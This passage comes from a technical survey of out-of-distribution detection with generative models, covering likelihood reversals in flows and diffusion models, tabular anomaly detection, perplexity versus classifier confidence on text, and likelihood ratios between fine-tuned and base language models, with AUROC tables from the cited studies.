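| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 |

Near outliers remain difficult. With a different generative model, subtracting the compressed size lowered AUROC on TinyImageNet from 0.642 to 0.589.

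*Resultant* (2024) shows when subtraction widens the gap between the groups' average scores. The gap changes by the inliers' mean background loss minus the outliers', which is +1.6 in the clothing example. If the outliers have the higher background loss, the gap shrinks, but detection doesn't always get worse. Traffic signs are among the more complex images in the tests by Serrà and colleagues, so their gap probably shrank. AUROC still rose, likely because subtraction also removes much of the variation in complexity within each group.

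*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) perturbs an input more strongly the less it resembles stored inliers, which corrects the ranking. The correction persists even when the flow receives only noise instead of the input. This suggests that the correction comes mostly from the comparison with stored inliers, and rather little from what the flow learned about them.

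### Denoising error in diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise that its developers have added to images, and its training loss is usually the squared error of the result. An obvious score for a new input is therefore how badly the model restores it. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, prove that this score can also be reversed, even for an ideal model. The loss gap at a given noise level is the sum of two parts:

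gap = (lowest possible error on outliers − lowest possible error on inliers) + mismatch

Each group's lowest possible error is that of an ideal denoiser made for that group. The mismatch is the extra error from using the inliers' denoiser on outliers, and it can't be negative. If the lowest possible error is 5 on inliers and 2 on outliers, and the mismatch is 1, then the outliers have an error of 2 + 1 = 3 and the gap is 3 − 5 = −2. As with likelihood, outliers that are easy to restore can look like inliers.

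DUO adds a second score that measures how strongly the network's internal features respond to small changes in the input. Combining the two scores improved average AUROC by about six percentage points over the strongest competing method.

Likelihoods calculated from a diffusion model can still be biased by complexity. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025), they correctly ranked eight of nine test sets built from protein families the model had not seen, but the bias remained, and the researchers had to add measurements of the path the model takes between data and noise.

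### Outliers inside and outside the training set

*ODIM* uses the loss of under-trained models to detect outliers in the training set, and it reports that loss also separates these outliers early in Glow's training. This doesn't contradict Glow's failure on inputs it never trained on, because the outliers *ODIM* scores are part of the training data.

Inlier priority arises because outliers in the training data compete with inliers for influence over the weights. An unseen outlier has no influence on the weights, so its loss depends only on whether what the model learned from inliers also helps to predict it. A model that learns from CIFAR-10 that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours can predict a smooth picture of a house number even better than it predicts CIFAR-10 images. Nalisnick and colleagues found that house numbers had a lower loss than CIFAR-10 images throughout training,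 so stopping early would not have prevented the reversal.

The evidence on training length is mixed for other data and models. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) found that partly trained flows detected unseen outliers at least as well as fully trained ones, and usually better. In *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025), a diffusion model's likelihood indicated another model's prediction errors better as training went from 100 to 500 epochs. Predicting errors differs slightly from detecting outliers, but the result shows that less training isn't always better.

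The kind of data may matter more than whether the outliers were in the training set. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, trained flows on clean inliers from the 47 tabular datasets in ADBench. The flows' loss averaged an AUROC of 0.858 on unseen outliers, the best of 14 methods, compared with 0.801 for an isolation forest.

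The team attributes this success to weaker correlations between variables and to having fewer of them, usually under 100. If the bell-curve example has 20 values instead of 3,072, outliers with a variance of 0.8 have an average loss only 2 below the inliers', while the inliers' losses have a standard deviation of 3.2. The two groups' losses overlap heavily, so the ranking is poor but far from completely reversed.

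The claim that reversals are rare on tabular data depends partly on how Kim and colleagues define them. They count a reversal only if most other detectors do better than the flow and the smallest of those advantages is substantial. On the yeast dataset, the flow's AUROC was below 0.5 and 7 of 13 other detectors did better, but one of them was ahead by only 0.0002, so yeast doesn't count as a reversal. The flow's high average AUROC is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on this definition.

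### Perplexity and MSP on text

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token. The total grows with the length of the text, so researchers often use perplexity, the exponential of the mean loss:

perplexity = exp(mean of −log p(token | earlier tokens))

If a model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.2, the mean loss is 1.50 and the perplexity is 4.5. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) used a model whose training text is public and found that perplexity correlated strongly with how often a statement's word sequences appeared in that text.

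*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) compares the perplexity of GPT-2, a small language model, with the MSP of RoBERTa, a classifier of similar size. It distinguishes semantic shift from background shift, such as a change of genre or style. MSP did better on both pairs of datasets with semantic shift, and perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 pairs with background shift. The table gives AUROC for some of these pairs.

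| Inliers | Outliers | Shift | Perplexity | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, five topics | News, other topics | Semantic | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| Encyclopedia, four classes | Encyclopedia, other classes | Semantic | 0.754 | 0.888 |
| Short film reviews | Business reviews | Background | 0.987 | 0.575 |
| Image captions (SNLI) | Several genres (MNLI) | Background | 0.967 | 0.756 |
| Several genres (MNLI) | Another collection (RTE) | Background | 0.680 | 0.765 |

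A change in features that don't help predict the label hardly affects a classifier's confidence. Perplexity depends on every word, so if only the topic changes, the many words unrelated to it can hide the effect of the few that are related.

MSP's low score on business reviews isn't necessarily a fault, because the classifier told positive reviews from negative ones about as accurately on business reviews (94.4%) as on film reviews (93.8%). Flagging the business reviews would have sent a person thousands of texts that the classifier handled well. On the SNLI–MNLI pair, however, accuracy fell from 90.1% to 77.9%, so flagging inputs by perplexity would have been useful.

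Predictable text can cause the same problem as simple images. Arora and colleagues tested sentence pairs to which other researchers had added "and true is true" five times. The repetition made the text easier to predict, and perplexity had an AUROC of 0.196, compared with 0.516 for MSP. Someone could add similar repetition to text to evade a perplexity detector.

### A tuned model and its base

A developer who has fine-tuned a language model usually also has the base model it came from, which can serve as the background model. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, use the ratio of the two likelihoods:

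log [p_base(x) / p_tuned(x)] = tuned loss − base loss

Suppose a firm tunes a model on legal documents. A contract has a total loss of 900 under the tuned model and 1,200 under the base model, and a short question about cooking has losses of 60 and 50. The tuned loss alone ranks the contract as more outlying because it is longer. Subtracting the base loss from the tuned loss gives −300 for the contract and +10 for the cooking question, which correctly ranks the cooking question as more outlying.

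With long newsgroup posts as inliers and short film reviews as outliers, a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had an AUROC of 0.008 using its likelihood alone and 1.000 using the ratio of its likelihood to the base model's. Perplexity would also have corrected for length, so this comparison exaggerates the benefit of using the base model.

Near outliers give a better test because their lengths should be closer to those of in-distribution inputs. The table gives AUROC on requests to digital assistants, where the outliers are requests of an unknown type. The last column gives results for an earlier method that uses class labels.

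| Dataset | Likelihood | Ratio | Method with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 0.960 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| SNIPS | 0.912 | 0.993 | 0.978 |
| CLINC150 | 0.821 | 0.917 | 0.982 |

The ratio nearly solves the first two without labels. On CLINC150, which has 150 known classes, its FPR95 was 38%, compared with 9% for the method that uses labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that labels help more when there are many classes.

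The ratio relies on outliers being ordinary language, which the base model predicts well. Spam text messages often contain deliberate misspellings, so the base model's loss is high too, and subtracting it makes the spam harder to detect. On these messages, the likelihood alone had an AUROC of 0.960, compared with 0.866 for the ratio. When the team tuned the second model on known spam, the ratio reached 1.000.

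The ratio can also fail on short questions. With a model tuned on mathematics, the ratio had an AUROC of only 0.214 on general reading questions. Such a model tends to answer other questions with irrelevant calculations, so its answers can be tested too. Applying the ratio to the answers alone raised AUROC to 0.638. Computing the ratio for the answer given the question raised it to 0.739, but this version had an AUROC of only 0.392 when a legal model received the same questions.

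The ratio is still a standard baseline. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) uses it as the main comparison for a method that tracks how a model's internal features change between layers. The two methods had comparable FPR95 on three sets of near outliers.

Perplexity alone remains competitive with other simple scores. *AP-OOD* (2026) tested a small language model trained on the Pile, a large and varied text collection. Perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.776 over five sets of outliers, compared with 0.678 for the Mahalanobis distance. But its AUROC ranged from 0.992 on Twitter posts to 0.483, about chance, on a collection of reports. The paper's own method, which learns how to combine the internal features of all the tokens in a text, averaged 0.867.

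Results for code models vary just as widely. In *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts* (2026), negative log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.993 when the programming language changed. When the code came from a different period, the best method tested, which measured distance between internal features instead of loss, reached only 0.676. A developer could therefore rely on loss to detect a file in the wrong language, but none of the methods tested would reliably show that a code model was out of date.
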